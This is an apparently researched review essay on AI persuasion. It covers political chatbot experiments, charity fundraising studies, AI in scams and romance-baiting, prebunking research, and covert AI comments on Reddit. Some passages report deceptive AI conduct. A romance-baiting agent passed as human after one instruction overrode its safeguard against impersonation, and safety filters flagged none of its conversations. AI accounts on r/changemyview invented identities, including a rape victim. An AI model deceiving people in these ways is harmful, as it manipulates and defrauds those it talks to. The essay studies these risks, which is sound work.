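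The American results also cast doubt on whether the method works equally well for both sides. The pro-Harris chatbot was more than twice as effective with Trump voters as the pro-Trump chatbot was with Harris voters. Harris voters may have been harder to persuade, or the models may have had better material about her policies, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Nor does it show that chatbots are more persuasive when they argue for better candidates or truer claims.

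Lin and colleagues experimented on voters shortly before real elections. They told all participants that they were talking to an AI and debriefed them afterwards, and they randomised which candidate the chatbot supported so that the experiments wouldn't shift opinion overall. In the United States, the chatbots supporting each candidate had different effects, so these may not have cancelled out exactly, but with about 2,300 participants any imbalance would have been tiny compared with the national vote.

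As with conspiracy theories, a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the ones people are least willing to have in ordinary life.

### Released and withheld

In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues stated that all code and replication materials were publicly available on GitHub, a website for sharing software. The *Science* version repeats this, but its data statement describes a narrower release. The researchers used GitHub and the Open Science Framework, a repository for research materials, to publish the analysis code and the aggregated data needed to reproduce the results, but they withheld the raw conversations. The supplement contains the full instructions for each persuasion strategy and describes the training methods, and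 the GitHub repository also holds the list of political positions.

The statement doesn't list the trained models or the judge among the released materials. The researchers couldn't have published the judge as a file, because it was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's service, which doesn't let customers download the models they train. They could in principle have published the retrained open models, but these had learned by imitation and had become barely more persuasive.

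The only reason the statement gives for withholding the conversations is privacy. Concern about misuse would have been an equally good reason, because someone would need those conversations, matched with each participant's change of opinion, to train a judge. Without them, a propagandist would have to pay for thousands of hours of participants' time to collect a similar set. The researchers who studied conspiracy theories put their far smaller set of conversations online for anyone to browse.

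### Value to propagandists and defenders

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even people with limited computing resources could use these techniques to build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models, for example to promote radical political or religious ideologies or stir up unrest in rival countries. Their experiments didn't test such uses. The researchers removed inappropriate positions from their list, so the results concern mainstream policy questions, on which people may be much easier to persuade than on whether to join an extremist movement.

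For most propagandists, persuasion training would hardly be worth the effort. Asking a model for facts and evidence added 2.3 points, as much as the judge added to open models, and requires no training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points without any persuasion training, compared with 9 points for the improved small model. The most useful finding for a propagandist is therefore probably that asking for facts and evidence makes a model more persuasive. That finding can be stated in one sentence, and the researchers could have withheld it only by not publishing the study.

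Persuasion training offers more to people whom AI companies would refuse to serve. A developer can block requests or close an account, but not once the model is running on someone else's laptop. These people would learn from the study that a small model is good enough, and that choosing among replies works but imitation doesn't. The second finding could save them months of wasted effort. A government or large technology company would gain less, since it could run its own experiments and may already have millions of conversations to learn from.

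The same results also help people defend against manipulation. Rules that restrict political profiling would do little about persuasive chatbots if personal information adds less than half a point. Rules that apply only to the largest models would miss a small model improved with a judge. Fact-checkers learn to be most suspicious of replies packed with statistics, which readers might otherwise take as a sign of reliability.

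Companies can also use these measurements to test their own products. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. A developer could catch such a change by running the same test before releasing each update.

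## Raising money for charity

Charities and fraudsters both try to persuade people to give them money. Most of the experiments on persuasive AI measured changes in opinion, which cost people nothing, so research on charitable giving is a better guide to whether the same skills could be used to get money from people.

### One hungry child

Fundraisers have long believed that one named person moves donors more than statistics about millions of people. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested this belief at a university in Pennsylvania. They paid 121 people five one-dollar bills each to complete a survey about technology, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter listed facts about hunger in Africa, such as food shortages affecting three million children in Malawi. The other had a picture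 of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Among people who read only the letter, those who saw the facts gave $1.17 on average and those who saw Rokia gave $2.83.

The rest of the participants first read a lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave Rokia $1.36, and the lesson did not make them more generous to the statistical victims. In a later experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut donations from $2.38 to $1.43. People also gave Rokia less if they had first done arithmetic than if they had answered questions about their feelings. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens the sympathy people quickly feel for one person without creating sympathy for the many.

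Identifying the recipient even slightly seemed to increase donations. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, found that people gave more towards a house for a needy family when the charity had already selected the family than when it had yet to do so, although nobody learned who the family was.

The effect has not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, the Rokia study's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no effect. The choice of victim explained about 6% of the variation in donations in the original experiment, but 0.3% or less in the replication. According to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, the effect also failed to appear in field experiments and in a registered report, a study whose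 plan a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Reviews that pool published studies still find a small benefit, but they tend to exaggerate effects because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

### Whether the appeal manipulates donors

If the original results are right, they support the charge of manipulation. Donors gave generously to Rokia only while they weren't thinking about how the appeal worked or about the other hungry children. Because this influence vanishes once people understand it, it looks a lot like the hidden influence that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum call manipulation. Such appeals can also send money where it does less good. The public gave over $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987, money that could have saved many lives elsewhere.

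A defender can answer that deliberating did not improve anyone's judgement. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give someone in need, so the people who gave Rokia $2.83 had not given too much. The lesson made donors more consistent by making them less generous. This kind of reflection can lead people to help nobody, since almost every disaster is smaller than some other one. On this view, sympathy is a sound response to a hungry child, and the people who read only the figures missed something.

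Small and colleagues also suggest that stories about individuals may be a "second best" solution that distorts where aid goes but raises more of it than any other appeal. This is a reason to think such stories do good, but an appeal can do good and still be manipulative.

Noggle's idea that manipulation works by inducing a mistake is more helpful here. Someone who gives because a real child is hungry has made no mistake. But Rokia's letter also said that any money would go to her, and a donor who believed this was mistaken, because it went to Save the Children. So a true story seems defensible if the charity is accurate about where the money goes. The failed replications weaken both the objection that Rokia's story manipulates donors and the argument for using it. If the story raises no more than statistics do, it can't be bypassing much judgement or bringing in extra aid.

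### The PersuasionForGood conversations

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, wanted to build a chatbot that would tailor its appeal to each donor. To collect examples of people persuading one another, they first recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave them questionnaires about their personality, moral values and way of making decisions. They then paired the workers and randomly assigned one person in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their task payment to Save the Children. Persuaders received tips on strategy with sample sentences. After at least ten turns of typed conversation, both people privately entered the amount they wanted to give.

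The resulting dataset, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 conversations among 1,285 people. In 54% of them the person on the receiving end donated something. The researchers labelled every persuader's sentence in 300 of the conversations, using ten strategies. Seven were appeals:

- logical arguments
- emotional appeals
- evidence of the charity's credibility, which was the most common strategy
- personal stories
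- practical information about how to donate
- "self-modeling", in which persuaders offered to donate themselves
- "foot-in-the-door", which begins with a small request and then raises it

The other three were types of question, about whether the person knew the charity, what they thought of it, and what relevant experiences they had.

Practical information was the only strategy that predicted whether people gave. Wang and colleagues note that the cause may run the other way, because people who have already decided to give will ask how to do it. Agreeable people, older people and people who placed a high value on caring for others were more likely to donate. Some strategies seemed to suit particular people. Emotional appeals, for instance, did better with extraverts. However, this analysis covered just 252 people and tested many combinations of strategy and trait, so a few would look significant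 by chance. The researchers warn against reading much into these results.

About four in ten of the people who agreed during the conversation to donate gave nothing when they filled in the private form, so promises are a poor measure of persuasion. This incidental result may be the most useful one for the study of fraud. Among the persuaders, 58% also gave nothing, so some of their offers to match a donation may have been insincere.

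Wang and colleagues call persuasion "a double-edged sword" in their ethics section and write that good intentions must come before engineering. They picked charity as their first task because it benefits children. They want designers to tell people when they are talking to a machine, let them contact the humans behind it, get consent before analysing their psychology, and monitor the conversations. These rules are sensible, but they only restrain people who are willing to follow them, and Wang and colleagues put the dataset and code online for everyone.

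Other researchers used the dataset to build chatbots. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) describes one that mixes facts about the charity with friendly responses to what the person has said. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024), a survey of the field, includes another that learned by trial and error from a score that rewarded persuasiveness, emotion, politeness, coherence and not repeating itself. A system trained on such a score would learn just as well if the charity did not exist, because the score does not measure whether the appeal is true. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, lists PersuasionForGood among the beneficial uses of persuasive language and warns that people could exploit better techniques for social engineering, which means tricking someone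 into handing over money or access.

### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026 researchers no longer needed a special dataset to make a chatbot persuasive. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which AI beat elite debaters had four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion. These participants weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments they discussed British policy issues.

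AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary members of an online panel did. The researchers also held a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants and hired roughly the top tenth, whom AI beat by 5.6 points. AI beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points, though they had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The elite debaters came closest to matching AI. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI's average.

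Coaching did not reliably help the debaters. Only limiting the AI to human speed and message length closed the gap, and this cut its checkable claims from around 37 per conversation to 12.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

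### Donations to Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues instead told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain in concrete terms what an individual donation achieves. They changed the instruction because earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that conversations packed with information, which are best at changing political attitudes, were less effective at producing political action.

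Claude was compared with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as before. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more.

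The claim that AI was more than three times as effective as professionals is based on the extra money each brought in. Many people would have given something anyway, so the difference in total donations was smaller. The published figures imply that Claude's total was perhaps a quarter to a half larger than the canvassers', which is still a large difference for a fundraiser. The difference came mostly from larger gifts, and partly from persuading more people to give.

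Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about. The biggest gap, 15 points on a 100-point scale, was for helping people form a specific plan to donate. This technique resembles the practical information that predicted giving in PersuasionForGood. But because Claude scored higher on all seven, the ratings may mostly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

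The canvassers were at some disadvantage because they had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text and couldn't use their voice or face. The stakes were also tiny, and the money was a bonus from the study. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave. This would matter much more to a charity that hopes for regular donors than to a fraudster, who may need only one payment.

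### AI in scams

Donors in these experiments had far less reason to be wary than the target of a scam. All three research teams raised money for Save the Children, a well-known charity, so donors didn't have to work out whether it was real. They also gave small sums that they had just received. A fraudster often wants someone's savings, and the target may already have heard warnings about scams.

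Official figures give some idea of the scale of the problem in the United States. Victims reported losses of $20.9 billion in total, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 22,364 cases and $893 million, or about 4% of the losses. The amounts were very different for the three kinds of scam that depend most on winning someone's trust:

| Type of scam | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
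|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
| Romance and other abuses of personal trust | $929 million | $19 million |
| Charity | $7.9 million | $0.5 million |

Only 19 complaints involved both charity and AI. Someone who loses $20 to a fake charity may never find out or may not report it, so the real total must be higher. Even so, reported losses to investment scams are more than a thousand times those to charity scams. Scammers make most of their money by promising people profits, and research on generosity is of little use for that.

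The AI column is probably a serious undercount, because victims can report only what they notice, and the FBI says many don't realise how far AI was involved. People inside the scams describe much wider use. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from criminal compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish their English, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history.

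Some scam compounds specialise in romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build the relationship. They told volunteers the study was about online relationships and asked them to message two people on WhatsApp every day for a week. One partner was a human with six hours of training in scammers' tactics, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human with 18%. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

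Only 22 people completed the experiment, so those percentages represent about ten people and four people. The two partners also recommended different apps, and the AI's may have been more appealing. The human partners were university staff, who presumably lacked the skill and desperation of people working in a scam compound. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending a stranger $50,000. The result makes it plausible that AI can win the trust a scam needs, but it doesn't show that AI can use that trust to get money.

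### Skill, identity, cost and scale

None of these studies varied persuasive skill separately from the other advantages AI gives a fraudster, but the interviews suggest how much each matters.

Skill seems to matter less in the early stages than one might expect. In one compound division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff did the scripted work of finding victims and gaining their trust. Recruits with no experience could start quickly by copying messages from a playbook. The gangs keep their most skilled people for the final stage, when the victim hands over money, and insiders considered that stage too important to leave to a machine. If AI is better than expert humans at getting people to pay, as the Save the Children experiment suggests, the gangs had not yet taken advantage of it.

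A false identity is essential at every stage. Workers bought identity documents for $70 to $100 to set up social media profiles, and used face-swapping software for short video calls. One survivor said a copy of a trading website cost a little over $200. Victims see invented profits on these sites and can often withdraw a small amount at first, which is more convincing than any argument. Some scams, such as those the FBI calls "distress" scams, need hardly any argument. A criminal may clone a relative's voice to make it seem that the relative is in trouble, and victims reported losing over $5 million this way in 2025.

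Fake identities also make a charity appeal easier to misuse than the psychology alone might suggest. Claude's facts about what a donation achieves persuaded people partly because a real charity backed them. A fraudster can invent the facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was making inaccurate claims. So checking that the charity exists and that the payment goes to it protects donors better than judging the quality of the appeal.

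Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to AI models, and named this as the main obstacle to automation. This could change as models become cheaper or police raid more compounds, since software doesn't need a guarded building.

AI has so far made the clearest difference to the scale of scams. The FBI reports that investment scammers use it to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Translation lets a worker who speaks only Chinese approach people in Arabic, Spanish or French. Some gangs were also testing systems that let one worker answer several victims at once. A scam that fails 99% of the time can still be profitable if each attempt costs almost nothing, so a fraudster may gain more from a large increase in the number of conversations than from a moderate increase in how persuasive each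 one is.

### What fraudsters could learn from the research

Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations from their contest with human experts and withheld the rest, this time citing both privacy and the risk that they could be misused to train persuasive models. PersuasionForGood is a public collection of conversations, their results, and each participant's psychological profile. It would be little use to a fraudster now because it is small, its persuaders were mostly amateurs, and an ordinary commercial model can already write better appeals than theirs.

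The romance-baiting study may be more useful to criminals. Gressel and colleagues explain how they made their agent pass for a human, with typing delays, small mistakes, a memory of previous days' conversations and a way of restarting ones that had gone quiet. They also include its personas and daily instructions. One sentence telling the models not to reveal that they were AI overrode the safeguard against impersonating people. The gangs have their own AI specialists, who could probably have worked most of this out, but the study would save a smaller operation some time.

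Publishing the study also exposed a weakness in the defences. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters. The filters flagged none of them, because a message asking how someone's day went is harmless on its own. The researchers reported the problem to the major AI companies, which would have struggled to fix it without knowing how such an agent works.

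## Teaching manipulation techniques as a defence

The researchers who built the romance-baiting agent reported the weakness it exposed to AI companies, which could try to fix it. Inoculation researchers instead teach manipulation techniques to the general public. Inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise and resist it later. People who want to use the techniques can take the lesson too, so publishing it makes sense only if it helps defenders more than attackers.

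### McGuire's vaccine and the Bad News game

The social psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it produces antibodies, and McGuire thought a weak attack on a belief could likewise prompt people to prepare for stronger ones. Researchers typically warn people that someone will try to change their minds, show them a feeble version of the argument and refute it. Early experiments mostly concerned beliefs so widely shared that people had never needed to defend them. McGuire also predicted that people would resist better if they produced their own counter-arguments than if someone else supplied them.

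Refuting one false claim in advance does little against the next one. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, psychologists at Cambridge, therefore switched from refuting individual claims to teaching manipulation techniques. With the Dutch media platform DROG, they developed a free online game called Bad News, in which players start as anonymous social media users and end up running a fake news empire. On a simulated version of Twitter, they gain followers and credibility by using six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that more than a million people have played it.

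Bad News is therefore also a short course in producing disinformation. A propagandist would learn very little from it, because anyone who has spent time on social media has seen all six techniques. It is harder to establish how much everyone else learns from it.

Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, randomly assigned about 200 people to play either Bad News or Tetris for 15 minutes. They rated the reliability of 18 invented tweets before and after playing, including one about a study showing that right-wing people lie more often than left-wing people. The average rating on a seven-point scale fell by 0.45 points after Bad News and 0.09 after Tetris, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Bad News players also became more confident in their judgements. But all 18 tweets were misleading, so someone who had come to distrust everything would have scored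 as well as someone who had learnt to spot manipulation.

### Better judgement or more doubt

Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory, which grew out of Second World War studies of radar operators. An operator can detect more enemy planes by getting better at telling planes from static, or by reporting more blips as planes and accepting more false alarms. The ability to tell the two apart is called discrimination, and the general tendency to favour one answer is called response bias.

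In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed existing data on Bad News and a similar game in this way. In studies where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made people more inclined to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. This could do more harm than good, because most of the news people see is true. Scimex's *Could an online game help to discern fake news from real?* describes a milder version of the problem in two experiments with more than 2,100 people, where Bad News helped players spot real examples of misinformation but slightly lowered their trust in real news.

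One study in India was an exception. Its 1,002 participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing Bad News, by 0.45 standard deviations. But they all saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants averaged 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. This study is weak evidence about inoculation in general because it had no control group and only two true headlines in each test, but the first study had the same flaws.

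Seabrooke and colleagues also suggest that the game might fail because the techniques it teaches are not unique to false news. Reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in highly polarised ways, for instance, so a reader who treats polarising language as a sign of falsehood will reject some accurate reporting.

Supporters of inoculation have replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical or more credulous overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Tom Stafford praises the rigour of this analysis but points out that all the experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false headlines that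 were unrealistically easy to spot, combining them would not remove it. In a 2023 experiment by a separate team, which Seabrooke and colleagues cite, Bad News made 353 Canadian undergraduates more sceptical without improving their discrimination.

Some of the scepticism may come from how researchers design their tests. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that people may become more suspicious when a study shows them mostly false items. Many studies of Bad News, including the Indian ones, do this.

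Inoculation probably improves judgement somewhat, but the benefit depends on what the lesson includes. In some experiments, the game Bad News worked slightly better with added exercises that told players whether their answers were right. In another experiment, teaching people to recognise emotional manipulation helped only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy.

### Getting the lesson to people

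Even an effective lesson has to reach its audience. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, advertised a 30-second video about emotional manipulation on Twitter. They listed 967,640 followers of accounts that had posted misinformation, and assigned some to this video and others to one about children's learning. For privacy reasons, Twitter targeted only a random part of any uploaded list, and the researchers estimate that about 7.5% of the people on theirs saw an advertisement. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared, but with so few people exposed, they could easily have missed one.

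The campaigns cost $15,563 for about 141,000 video views, or 11 cents per view. At that price, showing the video once to 100 million people would cost $11 million. Earlier research found that the video's effect fades within 48 hours. The effects of other forms of inoculation last longer, though often only a week or two. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports that top-up sessions can prolong the effect, but each session has to reach the same people again.

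Shortening the lesson makes it cheaper but less effective. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 50-second videos helped people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. Most of the 20-second versions did not, although they did help people recognise the technique they covered.

### 48 strategies from fact-checked claims

The designers of Bad News chose its six techniques themselves. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the techniques most common in misinformation. They then tested whether knowing these techniques helps attackers or defenders more.

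The researchers analysed 214,646 claims in 51 languages, dating from January 2019 to April 2024, from ClaimReview, a database of fact-checkers' verdicts. GPT-4o listed up to five persuasive tactics for each claim. This produced about 28,000 different descriptions, which two researchers merged into 48 strategies. The researchers then sorted most of these strategies into 13 groups.

Emotional appeals occur in 65% of the claims, appeals to authority in 50% and appeals to fear in 30%. Cherry-picking occurs in 20% and fabrication in only 1%, although GPT-4o could not always have known from a claim's wording whether it was made up. Some groups of strategies tend to occur together. In each of the 15 languages with the most claims, conspiracy theories occur with appeals to fear and with fabricated or unsupported information more often than chance would predict.

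These figures show which strategies are common, not which ones persuade people. They also can't show whether accurate news uses the same strategies less often, because fact-checkers had rated only 4% of the claims true.

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre suggests that common persuasion techniques often fail. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, showed 5,121 people in five European countries true and false statements about climate change, and tested the effect of adding seven widely used techniques. Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mainly with the true statements. Appeals to authority and false either-or choices raised agreement with false statements relative to true ones, but name-calling reduced agreement with both. A propagandist who copied popular techniques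 might therefore persuade fewer people than one who stated the falsehood plainly.

### A contest with simulated readers

To test whether the playbook could be misused, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 short false claims about 20 events, with five levels of guidance. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 100 American adults and rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. The simulated adults' profiles came from real people's answers to more than 500 survey questions.

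| Guidance given to GPT-4o | Average believability |
|---|---|
| A description of the event only | 2.68 |
| The list of 48 strategies | 2.79 |
| The 13 groups and how common each one is | 2.87 |
| The same, plus which groups occur together | 2.94 |
| The same, but with combinations typical of the topic | 2.93 |

The best guidance made the claims 0.26 points more believable, and the plain list of strategies produced the largest single increase. Even the most believable set scored lower than fact-checked claims that had already circulated about the same events, which averaged 3.13, so a propagandist could have done better by copying those.

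For the defence, the researchers briefed the simulated readers on the 13 groups, how common each is and which occur together. The briefing ended with a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. The briefing lowered ratings of the false claims by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.17 for a simple prompt to consider whether the claim was accurate. For the most believable set, it eliminated the 0.26-point gain and left ratings 0.32 points below those of claims written without guidance.

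The defence wins easily on these figures, but no human readers took part. Guo and colleagues thought it inappropriate to show people so much false text written to persuade, and they state that the results are about machine evaluators, not human persuasion. The contest also used only false claims, so evaluators that distrusted everything would have appeared to succeed, as in the early test of Bad News against Tetris.

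A separate test with 40 true claims and 240 false ones suggests that GPT-4o-mini did become more discerning. The briefing raised its average rating from 4.03 to 4.69 for true claims and lowered it from 3.25 to 2.63 for false ones. The reminder was important for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given the strategies without it, the model became more doubtful about true claims but not about false ones.

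The contest also gave the attacker no chance to adapt. GPT-4o followed the playbook without being told that readers would be briefed on it. A real propagandist could study the briefing and avoid the techniques it taught people to suspect.

### The trial with 749 people

In July 2026, the researchers tested the briefing on 749 American adults, assigning each to one of five groups. The groups received the full briefing, the strategies without the reminder, the reminder alone, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Each person then rated 20 claims, of which 7 were true. Without a briefing, people rated true claims 2.05 points more believable than false ones. With the full briefing, the gap was 2.28 points. The 0.23-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.58, so the trial did not show that the briefing improves average discernment. The same briefing had widened GPT-4o-mini's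 gap by 1.29 points, which suggests that simulated readers poorly predict how much people will benefit.

The briefing did seem to help with unfamiliar topics. It widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims on topics people said they knew little about, but by only 0.04 for familiar ones. The researchers had planned to test for this difference. It makes sense, because someone who knows the facts has less need to judge a claim by its style. However, participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced their ratings. About 15% of those assigned to learn the strategies dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so those who finished may have been more motivated.

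The average rating of true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09. The lesson therefore doesn't seem to have made people more sceptical of true claims, which is the main fault critics find in Bad News, though its benefit was also small.

### One attacker, many readers

Every reader in the simulated contest received the briefing, so the contest is not good evidence that publishing manipulation techniques favours defenders. An attacker who obtains the techniques once can add them to the instructions for every claim a model writes, whereas defenders have to teach them to each reader before the false claims arrive, and again when the lesson fades.

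The briefing lowered ratings of the most believable claims by about 0.58 points. By a rough calculation from the published figures, defenders would have to brief about 45% of the audience to cancel the attacker's 0.26-point gain on average. If they reached 7.5%, as in the Twitter campaigns, the average rating would fall by only 0.04 points, and the people they missed would be as exposed as before.

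The calculation looks worse for real people, because the briefing lowered their belief in false claims by only 0.23 points. The study did not test whether the attacker's gain is as large with people as with simulated readers, but if it is, even briefing everybody would not quite cancel that gain.

Briefing 45% of a national audience would be extremely ambitious. As APA points out, people have to choose to take part in prebunking, and those who do are probably not the most easily misled. In the trial, participants who received the full briefing typically took about seven minutes longer than those who received none, and some people quit during the briefing despite being paid. Participants whom chatbots misled about conspiracy theories all received a correction within minutes, but nobody can arrange that for a propagandist's audience.

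Defenders are in a better position when software reads the posts. A social network that uses a language model to flag suspicious posts could add the briefing to the model's instructions once, just as an attacker can, and protect all its users. The tests with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are most relevant to this use. Openness could well favour defence here, if the network wants to use the briefing and the model doesn't flag too many accurate posts.

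Attackers improved by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and experienced propagandists already use the techniques, so these findings don't make a strong case for secrecy. They do mean that inoculation researchers can't justify publication simply by pointing out that the briefing had a larger effect than the attack.

### Restricted access

Anyone can play Bad News, but Guo and colleagues withheld their database of claims labelled by strategy, the briefings that teach the strategies, the prompts and scripts for writing false claims, and the 2,000 claims from the contest. They acknowledge that the tactics are already common, but argue that organising them in one place may make them easier to use. They also warn that someone could use the materials to build or train models for deceptive persuasion.

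Researchers can ask the authors for access, and the authors say they will review each request individually, considering the applicant's credentials, purpose and commitment to reducing the risk of misuse. Once a journal accepts the paper, they plan to publish their analysis code, the 280 claims used to test discernment, the models' ratings and anonymised data from the human trial.

These restrictions would not hinder an attacker much. The paper lists and defines all 48 strategies, and that list alone produced the largest step in the attack. It also reports how common each group is and charts which groups occur together, so a patient attacker could reconstruct most of the best guidance. Recreating the labelled database would take more work, but the fact-checks are public and GPT-4o did the initial labelling.

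Withholding the briefings mainly inconveniences defenders. A teacher or a small social network can't use the tested version without applying for it, and may not have a university researcher's credentials. An attacker would gain little from the briefings, since they mostly arrange the published definitions and figures into a lesson. The case for withholding the prompts for writing false claims is stronger, because few people need them for defence.

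## Covert persuasion outside the laboratory

Unlike the researchers in the chatbot experiments, a real manipulator has to find an audience, and will usually hide either that a machine is writing or the purpose of the messages. Two field experiments tested persuasion under these conditions, and their results seem to conflict. In one, comments secretly written by AI on Reddit appeared to be three to six times as persuasive as human ones. In the other, a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks moved opinion by about one percentage point.

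### AI accounts on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, using accounts that passed as human. Users of the forum post an opinion they accept may be flawed, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

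The university has not named the researchers, but their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. For generic replies, language models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third kind, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on comments that had won deltas. For each reply, the software produced 16 drafts, and a model judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. The winning draft was posted after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

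A member of the team checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. Even so, the team used the accounts to pose as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of them. In about 43%, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. A language model has no job and no past, so all of these claims were false. Comments appealed to first-hand experience more often (65%) than to formal credentials (4%). These figures don't show how many of the lies were serious, because they count an invented job in the technology industry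 the same as an invented rape.

### The three- to sixfold advantage

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers kept only the 478 that were still on the forum. Personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%. Human comments won one about 3% of the time.

The researchers assigned the three kinds of AI comment at random, so the comparison among them is sound. Personalisation made no detectable difference, so the researchers seem to have gained nothing by profiling people without their permission, which was one of the things users objected to most. Imitating successful comments roughly halved the success rate, and it had barely helped in the British political experiments.

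The comparison with humans is much weaker. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to humans or AI. They compared the AI comments, each selected from 16 drafts, with all direct human replies, including hasty ones. They did make some allowance for this by counting a human reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it, and the result held when they adjusted for how early each comment appeared.

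The researchers also made a fairer comparison, between the AI and individual users. The AI's personalised comments did better than about 98% of experienced users, who had each already won at least 30 deltas. This makes it unlikely that careless human comments explain the whole gap. However, experienced users choose which posts to answer, and nobody knows whether they choose easier or harder targets.

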